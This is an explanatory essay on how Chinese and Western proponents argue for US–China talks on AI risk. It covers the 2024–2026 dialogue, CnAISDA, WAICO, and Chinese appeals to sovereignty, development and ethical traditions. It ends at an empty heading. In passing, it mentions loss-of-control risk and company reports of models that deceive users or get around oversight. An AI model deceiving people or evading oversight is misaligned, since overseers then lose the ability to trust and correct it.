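# How Chinese and Western arguments for US–China talks on AI risk differ

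## Who is arguing for US–China talks on AI risk, and what has happened so far?

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, began government talks on its risks in 2024 and resumed them after a gap of about two years. Officials, scholars and scientists in both countries want the talks to continue, though for different reasons. Chinese proponents tend to stress equal standing between the two powers, every country's right to develop, and a role for poorer countries in making the rules. Western proponents (Americans, Canadians, Britons and other Europeans, including AI companies) tend to start from the fear of a catastrophe and the practical problem of dealing with a rival that could cause or help prevent one.

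### What the talks are and what they are about

"Engagement" here means any talks, exchanges or agreements between the United States and China about the risks of AI, official or unofficial. Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between government representatives, who can commit their states. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as scholars, scientists and retired officials. They cannot commit their governments, so they are free to suggest ideas that a serving official could not. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join experts in a private capacity, so that they can listen and speak without stating their government's position.

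The risks under discussion fall roughly into three kinds. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct. Systemic risk is harm from AI's wide adoption, such as lost jobs or dependence on a few suppliers. Most arguments about misuse and loss of control are about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

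### Official contacts since May 2024

The first Track 1 talks on AI risk took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and ended without a joint statement. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing that agreement. The agreement remains the best-known result of the early talks. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risk until 2026.

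President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and thought they could start within four to eight weeks. aisafetychina noted that China had not confirmed this timetable.

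The talks started in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Trade took up much of the agenda. After the meeting, Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the session the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva, but diplomats and security officials ran that meeting. In 2026 the officials in charge of tariffs are also in charge of the AI talks.

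At the end of Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a standing AI dialogue and an incident channel through which each can tell the other about a serious AI incident. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

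A month later, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited sources who said the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting. Trump and Xi held that meeting, their third of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, speaking for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump cautioned there that AI rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments stand by it, that commitment goes well beyond the 2024 statement,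 which covered only nuclear weapons, but for now it rests on Bessent's description in an interview.

### Did the November round take place?

In September the two governments had also set a date for the next round of the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the date as "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Bessent had been more specific, saying in a CNBC interview summarised in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that he expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel.

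The signs from November are mixed. He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held a video call on 6 November. The Chinese summary in Yicai's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026) records a Chinese complaint about recent American trade restrictions but does not mention AI. Four days later, Bessent promised in a New York speech that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November.

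The leaders discussed AI in November, but as of early December there appears to be no public confirmation that a separate round of the dialogue took place. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, the two governments may regard the summit itself as the round, or the round may have been delayed, as the start of the talks was from early summer to September. The lack of confirmation is a little more telling because China promptly announced a meeting on trade. The Board of Trade, which also came out of this year's summits, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to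 begin with something easy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

### Chinese proponents

Xi and the ministries speak for the state. Below them, ambassadors and official newspapers have some freedom to choose their tone. Before the Beijing summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and for the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, named AI safety as a shared challenge alongside climate change. Among former officials, the best-known advocate is Fu Ying, once a vice minister of foreign affairs, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.

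Most of the detailed argument comes from universities and state think tanks. aisafetychina collected some of it from the days around the Beijing summit. At Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow topics on which the two countries' interests overlap. Sun Chenghao, also at CISS, wanted to build on the 2024 nuclear statement, which Sun treats as a commitment that still holds. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), insisted on reciprocity and on including developing countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, published an essay arguing that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS),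 had already called in January for reviving Track 1 talks. All but Zhao published between 11 and 14 May. The timing suggests they were writing for people watching the summit, and perhaps that the authorities had no objection.

Scientists came to the subject earlier than most of these scholars. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, begins with a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures took part in two events in 2023 that helped make this worry respectable in China: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised.

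### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these people now speak through the same organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its representatives present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes founded by Britain, the United States and other countries. The people it puts forward include Fu Ying; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

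CnAISDA is only partly comparable to the British and American safety institutes, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or biology. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that CnAISDA did not do this testing. It represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It has no laboratory of its own and is a coalition of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua, where its listed address and telephone number are. Some members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from chemical weapons advice to outputs that the government thinks harmful to China's image, and outsiders sometimes find it hard to judge how good the tests are.

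CnAISDA's leaders claim government support, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but the exact relationship and the government's reasons for supporting the association are unclear. Both affect how far a foreign counterpart can rely on it. Singer and colleagues think the wish to take part in global discussions probably counted for more than fear of catastrophe, since the first priority of China's leadership is growth through AI. The association's name is consistent with either motive, because the English puts safety before development, while the Chinese, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", reverses the order. CnAISDA gives Western institutes someone to talk to about frontier risk, but an agreement with it would not by itself change how any Chinese company tests a model.

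### Western proponents

The most visible Western proponent in 2026 is Bessent, a serving official who leads the American delegation. He argues publicly that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" need more transparency between them. Former officials argued for talks earlier. In 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the two countries should begin talks on limiting AI's dangers.

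Think tanks supply much of the rest by studying Chinese policy, as Carnegie does, and by hosting discussions. The Brookings Institution in Washington held one on the new dialogue in October 2026, which China Daily covered for readers abroad in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scientists hold their own meetings, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series that started in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, helped found the series, and Yao has been a leading Chinese participant.

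AI companies are harder to classify, because they supply some of the evidence of risk but are also part of what the governments have to discuss. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports of models that deceive their users or get around oversight, and Singer and colleagues cite these among the growing, though still inconclusive, evidence for catastrophic risk. Now Finance reported that when Bessent spoke to CNBC in September about runaway AI agents, he gave the example of a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for open AI tools, and blamed OpenAI's management for it. A company that calls for talks also has a commercial interest in what the talks restrict and whom the restrictions apply to.

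### How much weight a statement carries

A speech by Xi or Trump commits a government more than a ministry's press conference does, and a scholar's article commits it least, but none of these is a treaty. Most of what is publicly known about the official meetings comes from readouts, the accounts that each government publishes of its own meetings. Each government chooses what to include, so an agreement that appears in both readouts is better evidence than one that a single official describes on television.

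Scholars' articles are still worth reading because, in China, academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach the leadership. Singer and colleagues describe some of them as regular advisers to senior party figures. An article by someone at Tsinghua may therefore show which options are under discussion, though not which one Beijing will choose. A Chinese expert who publishes in English is addressing foreigners, and will probably put more weight on common ground than one who writes in Chinese for officials concerned with growth. The same caution applies to an American official who talks about cooperation to a friendly audience a week before a summit.

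Views also differ within each country. When Trump agreed in September to the incident channel his Treasury secretary had negotiated, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

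## How do sovereignty, development and inclusiveness figure in the Chinese case?

Chinese officials and scholars rarely set out their argument for talks from start to finish. Officials publish principles for the whole world, while scholars write about what the two countries might do at the next summit. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The most serious risks of AI cross borders, so no country can manage them alone.
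2. China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, have most of the means to manage them.
3. Talks between the two are legitimate only if they meet as equals.
4. Safety measures must not cost any country its development.
5. The results must serve all countries, including those that were not in the room.

So the two countries should talk on equal terms about a limited set of shared dangers, and bring what they agree on into a framework open to everyone.

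The first two claims are reasons to hold talks, and the other three are conditions on how the talks should go. Someone could accept the reasons without accepting all the conditions.

Scholars give most of the reasons for talks. An essay from Tsinghua University's CISS names cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and disinformation as areas where problems in one country can quickly spread to others. Xiao Qian says, according to aisafetychina, that a government could mistake a malfunction in another country's AI system for a deliberate attack. Xue Lan told the *People's Daily* in July 2026 that perhaps only China and the United States have the talent and computing power to build the largest models. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the interview.

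The conditions come mostly from three official texts. The first is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The second, the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, followed in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The third is Xi's speech at that conference a year later, the first he gave there in person. In it he offered four "observations", on open innovation, security, respect between civilizations and global governance (Xi, *Full text*, 2026).

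None of these texts proposes talks between China and the United States. Xi's speech mentions the United States once, as the place where young scholars first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence 70 years ago. The government has argued for the dialogue elsewhere, for instance on 19 May, when the foreign ministry said that the two countries, as major AI powers, needed to work together on AI's development and governance. But the official case for universal rules is much longer and more detailed than the case for a bilateral channel, and scholars have had to work out how the two fit together.

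### Sovereignty and equal terms

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) invokes sovereignty mainly to protect countries that buy AI from abroad. It asks suppliers to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) makes national sovereignty a general principle and pairs it with respect for "developmental differences", which leaves room for countries to regulate AI differently. In Shanghai, Xi was more pointed. He said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place one country's security above that of others. He named no country, though American export controls are an obvious target.

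In talks with the United States, sovereignty is a question of who tests whose models and by what standard. Cai Cuihong gives the fullest answer in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026). She begins by conceding an American advantage. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China, and the United States also leads in advanced chips, cloud platforms and systems for evaluating models. She objects that the United States is turning this lead into power over the rules. China, she writes, will not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments, technology reviews or compliance systems that the United States defines alone.

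Cai wants cooperation to rest on reciprocity, boundaries and openness. Under reciprocity, the two governments would exchange views on classifying risks, reporting incidents, evaluating models and detecting deepfakes. They could also compare methods of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In Cai's view, China could agree to compatible evaluation formats and a shared vocabulary of risk, but not to treating one country's test results as an international standard. Safety evaluations also should not become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of a model's weights (the parameters learned in training), its training data or its core engineering details.

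Cai wants boundaries on what the talks cover. She would include cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She does not want "AI security" to become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people. She also wants openness to other countries, meaning that the rules should not belong to a few technological powers and that developing countries should help to write them.

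Reciprocity alone would not rule out inspections, since two countries could open their models to each other on identical terms. Cai's resistance to audits must therefore have another basis, presumably the protection of commercial and national secrets. An American offer of symmetrical access would not address that concern.

Her fear of one-sided rules has some basis in what Bessent said the same week. He told CNBC that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also said that it would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then roll them out to the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports both remarks but also interprets the American position as a first public admission that China is a peer that can stand "on equal footing". That interpretation is generous, since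 Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us".

Part of the disagreement is over what equality means. Cai accepts that the United States is ahead in several fields, but argues that a technical lead does not entitle a country to write the rules, just as a larger army does not give it an extra vote in the UN General Assembly. Bessent argues that the talks are possible because of that lead. Officials with these two views could probably still agree on how to report an incident, but they would find it much harder to agree on whose safety test counts.

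It is also unclear how far China would extend the principle to others. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Johanna Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and data. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, despite its calls for respect for other cultures. Chinese officials would see no inconsistency, because China does not regard Taiwan as a state. But the example still suggests that China puts its political claims ahead of cultural diversity when the two conflict.

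### Development and the "new historical injustice"

The Initiative puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress. The Action Plan leans further towards growth. Only one of its thirteen points, the tenth, is mainly about safety. Most of the others cover topics such as infrastructure, data, energy, industrial use and training, although several also mention safety.

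This emphasis follows from treating the lack of AI as a harm in itself. In Shanghai, Xi listed four questions that humanity faces over AI. One was about security, another about ethics, and a third about how to bring AI to everyone "when the divide keeps widening". On this view, governance would still have failed if AI were perfectly safe but belonged to a few rich countries.

The phrase "new historical injustice" comes at the end of Xi's fourth point, in a sentence about helping the Global South to build its own capacity and narrow the gap in AI. Xi did not say what the old injustice was. Earlier in the speech he credited the steam engine, electricity and the internet with giant leaps in development, so he probably meant that countries which gained late or little from those inventions should not be left behind again. News coverage is sometimes unclear about who would suffer the injustice.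 *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) connects the phrase with access for developing countries in its main text, but a photo caption on the same page describes Xi as trying to spare China itself from injustice.

The confusion is understandable, because the argument also reflects China's own history. Xue points out that earlier industrial revolutions took place in Europe and the United States, and their technologies were already mature when they reached China. The interviewer asked whether this had left China with a collective fear of falling behind. Xue agreed that the concern exists, but added that China is now in the leading group and has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as the leading countries did in the first two industrial revolutions. China can thus make the argument from injustice both as a former latecomer and as a country that can now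 help latecomers. Costigan notes that China's claim to belong to the developing world is harder to sustain as its economic power grows.

People can be excluded from using AI when it doesn't support their language. The *People's Daily* journalist who interviewed Xue had met an Ethiopian representative at the conference who found Chinese AI particularly useful because it could support Amharic. The journalist put the number of Amharic users at more than 100 million, and AI developers may have overlooked them for a long time.

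Xi's condition that safety must not hold back any country's development probably means that no country should have to give up development so that another can feel secure or stay ahead. He cannot mean it literally, because that would rule out nearly every safety measure. Testing delays a product, and withholding a dangerous model denies it to someone who would have used it well. In the same speech, Xi asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which place some burden on development. The weaker reading is compatible with quite strict rules, provided that they apply to everyone and that poorer countries get something in return.

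Even the weaker version is in tension with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Measures that stop a criminal group from obtaining a model may also stop a hospital in a poor country from running one. Most people would accept that restriction for a model that could help design a biological weapon, but someone whose argument starts from unequal access would still see it as a real loss for people who had no say in it.

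China's offer is modest compared with the language of historical injustice. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional or political groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and a weather warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. He attached no sum of money to the pledges and did not offer computing power, which Cai puts first among the gaps developing countries need help to close.

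### The United Nations and the fear of a closed club

Chinese texts consistently favor making AI rules at the United Nations. In the Initiative, China supported discussions within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI. The Action Plan called the UN the "main channel" and backed two of its new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by the news site Jiemian, gave the UN the "central role" and called for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries.

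The reason Xue gives is legitimacy, since the UN has 193 member states and a country that defies one of its decisions faces moral condemnation. The UN also has practical attractions for China, because developing countries are a large majority there and the General Assembly has already adopted by consensus China's resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a set of comments gathered by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies. In it, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China favours UN processes in which governments decide over ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society also have a voice.

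This way of thinking contrasts the UN with a closed club. Premier Li Qiang warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" in July 2025, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries. Cai would bring in the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, which set technical standards, as well as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, in which China has a large say and the United States is not a member.

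Most of these speakers presumably have a club of rich democracies in mind, but their words would apply equally to a club of just the United States and China. For example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His Chinese hosts welcomed the remark.

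### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In 2025 China also began to build its own institution. Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference that issued the Action Plan, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the UN does not run it. In 2023, by contrast, China spoke of an institution that would grow out of discussions inside the UN.

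Membership grew quickly. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony.

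Ratification has only begun. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, as Xinhua reported in Chinese. Guo still described WAICO as an organization in preparation, so any judgement of its work is a forecast.

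Formally, WAICO's Council will make decisions and its Secretariat will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: training people and sharing technology so that developing countries benefit from AI, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI governance. The founding agreement mentions safety, but none of these priorities resembles testing frontier models or responding to an AI accident. WAICO will therefore probably not take over the subjects of the US–China dialogue.

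### Does WAICO spread dependence on Chinese technology?

In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning Chinese chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. She also calls WAICO more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies. Developing countries cannot afford the best American models, and they are wary of institutions they did not help to build.

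CEPA's *Why China's Open Source Message Wins*, from a Washington think tank, argues that free models do not remove dependence, because a country that can run a downloaded model without the developer's permission still relies on what surrounds it, such as chips and cloud services. The University of Virginia's *Digital Infrastructure as a PRC Strategic Resource* (2026) describes how this dependence could develop. Chinese companies first sell hardware that a country urgently needs, then supply the software and AI platforms that it uses every day. The government adapts its regulations to these systems, and the project becomes a template for sales elsewhere. The paper is about Chinese digital infrastructure in general, so it does not establish whether WAICO has taken this route, only that it could.

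The comparison with Belt and Road comes from China as well as from Western critics. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* quotes Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University, who argues that China's AI programme could extend that model into the digital sphere. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová suspects that Chinese norms will spread more through infrastructure and models than through WAICO's documents. So far, she thinks, the organization mostly seems to group together things that China was already doing with individual countries.

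Xue replies that WAICO complements the UN. He told the *People's Daily* that the UN has the legitimacy to set a direction, but that many issues then need concrete action, which WAICO can provide. He called the idea that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas "a complete misconception".

This answers only one of the two criticisms, because an organization can complement the UN and still make its members dependent on Chinese suppliers. When the interviewer asked what China's AI industry stood to gain, Xue said that Chinese companies might deploy AI systems and build infrastructure in member countries, and that new uses developed there could help companies at home. He thinks this benefits both sides, provided it happens on market principles. Schaefer expects much the same sales but disagrees with Xue about their consequences.

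Which of them is right will depend on details that are not yet public, such as who pays for WAICO, how its Council votes, and whether its matching service is open to suppliers from other countries. It will also depend on what realistic alternatives many members have. A country without a frontier AI company will rely on another country's technology, and Blablová notes that rapid changes in American policy, including a brief licensing requirement for foreign access to Anthropic's models, can make China look like the steadier supplier. Having two possible suppliers is safer than having one, so WAICO could reduce dependence for countries that use it to bargain and increase it for those that do not.

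### Can two countries make rules for everyone?

The Chinese case depends on claiming both that China and the United States have a special responsibility, because only they have the means, and that rules for AI must come from everyone. These claims are hard to combine. The difficulty is clearest in CICIR's view that only these two countries can lead, which leaves the other 191 UN members little to do except follow.

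Chinese scholars propose two ways to combine bilateral talks with wider participation. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) proposes dividing the work, with the bilateral channel handling crisis communication, military risks, misuse and emergencies, and multilateral bodies ensuring that AI's benefits are widely shared. Sun Chenghao proposes starting with the two countries and adding others later. He would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, and then bring it into the UN.

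The argument for dividing the work is convincing when an agreement governs only how the two countries deal with each other. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing takes nothing away from Kenya or Brazil, and would benefit them if it prevented a crisis. The argument is less convincing for products that the whole world uses. If the two governments agreed on how to test frontier models before release, or on which models were too dangerous to publish, their agreement would in practice be a universal rule, even if its text bound only two states, because nearly all such models come from American and Chinese companies.

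Sun's approach handles this better, at least in principle, because other countries can reject or amend a text before it applies to them. But the first draft usually shapes the final one, and a text that took two rivals months to negotiate will be hard to reopen. Where China takes the text also matters. WAICO would be a strange choice because the United States is not a member. The UN is the obvious choice because both powers and the affected countries already belong to it.

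Many Western proponents would start with the United States and China anyway, partly for reasons that Chinese scholars share. The technology is concentrated in these two countries, and the most dangerous misunderstandings would be between their armed forces. The Fudan researchers cite a Brookings argument that the two countries need working channels for reporting incidents and communicating in a crisis, even if neither accepts hard limits on what it builds. They also describe a moderate American camp that believes cooperation against terrorists and criminals requires only a shared interest, not strategic trust. Two governments can act on such an interest much faster than 193 can reach consensus. A president who fears that rules will slow innovation is also more likely to accept a hotline to Beijing than a UN treaty.

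Starting with only the US and China leaves a gap, because criminals in a third country can misuse a model that neither government controls any longer. Western proponents would generally address this later by asking other countries to join. The Chinese argument is that other countries should have a voice from the beginning, although no Chinese text explains how Kenya or Indonesia, for example, would get one in a meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng. The question would arise early, in the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. Neither government has announced a way for other countries to comment on those methods before companies start to use them.

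## What do ethical traditions and state-led governance add to the Chinese case?

Chinese proponents also argue that China can bring its own moral vocabulary and regulatory experience to the talks. The vocabulary includes phrases such as "people-centred" AI and "harmony" between humans and machines, and draws on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought. China also already makes companies register, assess and label AI services, so proponents argue that its government ought to be able to carry out whatever it agrees with Washington. The argument from experience is much stronger, because Western proponents have reached most of the same conclusions without the moral vocabulary.

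### Where the vocabulary comes from

The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) uses the phrases "people-centred" and "AI for good". China submitted it to a meeting in Geneva on the treaty covering certain conventional weapons (Xinhua, 2022). "People-centred" translates *yi ren wei ben*, roughly "taking people as the root". "AI for good" translates *zhineng xiangshan*, or intelligence that tends towards goodness. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) reads *xiangshan* as an echo of Mencius, the Confucian philosopher who thought that people naturally incline to the good. The position paper's requests are less distinctive. It asks governments to make developers keep AI "always under the control of humans", to avoid using risky technologies prematurely and to prepare for worst cases.

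Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is largely responsible for the place of "harmony" in Chinese AI policy. He wrote a set of Harmonious AI Principles in 2018. Later that year, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world, of which Zeng's was the only Chinese one. It found that most focused on human benefit, and it recommended a "harmonious" approach that would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

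Zeng was the lead drafter of the May 2019 *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which leading Chinese universities endorsed. Under the heading "Harmony and Cooperation", the *Principles* called for cooperation across regions and organizations to "avoid malicious AI race". They also called for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence. Three weeks later, a national expert committee put "Harmony and friendliness" first in its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, of which Zeng was a main author. Officials already knew the word "harmony" from President Hu Jintao's promotion of a "harmonious society" from 2004.

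The meaning of harmony changed when it became part of official policy. Zeng had proposed it as a step beyond human-centred design, but under the committee's 2021 ethical norms, AI should be both people-centred and in harmony with humans. In the official version, harmony mostly means that machines should serve people well.

Respect for the diversity of civilizations is the most political of these phrases. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine that diversity. Di Toro cites a classical basis for the idea in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius: the noble person is in harmony with others but does not conform to them. According to CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), Xue Lan explained the phrase on state television by talking about languages and cultures that AI may represent poorly. The 2022 position paper applies a similar idea to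 rules, claiming that governments should build ethical systems "suited to their national conditions". This is close to the argument from sovereignty, but it gives culture as the reason.

### Do the traditions change the conclusion?

Song Bing, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, makes the fullest philosophical case. Song edited *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers. According to the institute, the Chinese edition includes a chapter by Zeng, so the philosophers and the people who draft principles overlap.

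In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song tries to explain why China has seen less panic than the West about existential risk from AI. Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't place humans at the top of the universe, so a more capable being is less of an affront. The *I Ching*, an ancient book that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, treats constant change as normal. All three traditions also teach that social good begins with self-cultivation, which leads Song to suggest that humans may be "the crux of the problem". Song therefore argues that people who want safe AI should give up their "zero-sum competition mentality".

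The last step supports engagement, but the others could easily weaken the case for it. If a superintelligent machine would be one more kind of powerful being, there is less reason to hurry into talks. Song also reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will exceed human intelligence, which was an easier position to hold when she wrote than it is now.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese attitude these traditions explain. A Big Think essay objects that Song relies on schools whose early followers often criticized machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, an old gardener refuses a simple device for lifting water because he thinks machines corrupt the heart. Japan also complicates the explanation because it shares much of China's Buddhist and Confucian heritage, yet has low trust in government and a general "doomsday malaise" (Fung and Etienne, 2021, *Confucius,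 Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*). In the interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue explains the difference more simply, saying that Western societies still remember how painful the earlier industrial revolutions were and China has no such memory.

Xue's position shows that the practical conclusion depends little on the ethical tradition, since a Western safety researcher would reach it without drawing on Mencius. Xue describes humans and AI as partners, with neither as the other's master. His interviewer pointed out that a partner is an agent in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it under control. Xue accepted that this would be contentious, but said that humanity must retain ultimate control.

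The traditions probably matter more for how China presents an agreement. Chinese officials can describe cooperation on AI as an expression of Chinese values, which is easier to defend at home than adopting a Western concern. The *Analects* line also gives them a respectable way to say that two governments can work together without having the same rules.

Western critics distrust the vocabulary for a related reason. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, warns that "human rights" in the 2019 governance principles does not imply liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" means stability as the Communist Party defines it. MERICS suggests that even human–machine harmony may be a way to prepare society for more monitoring. An American negotiator would be wise to ask what a phrase requires before putting it in a joint text.

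### Wording and requirements in the ethics documents

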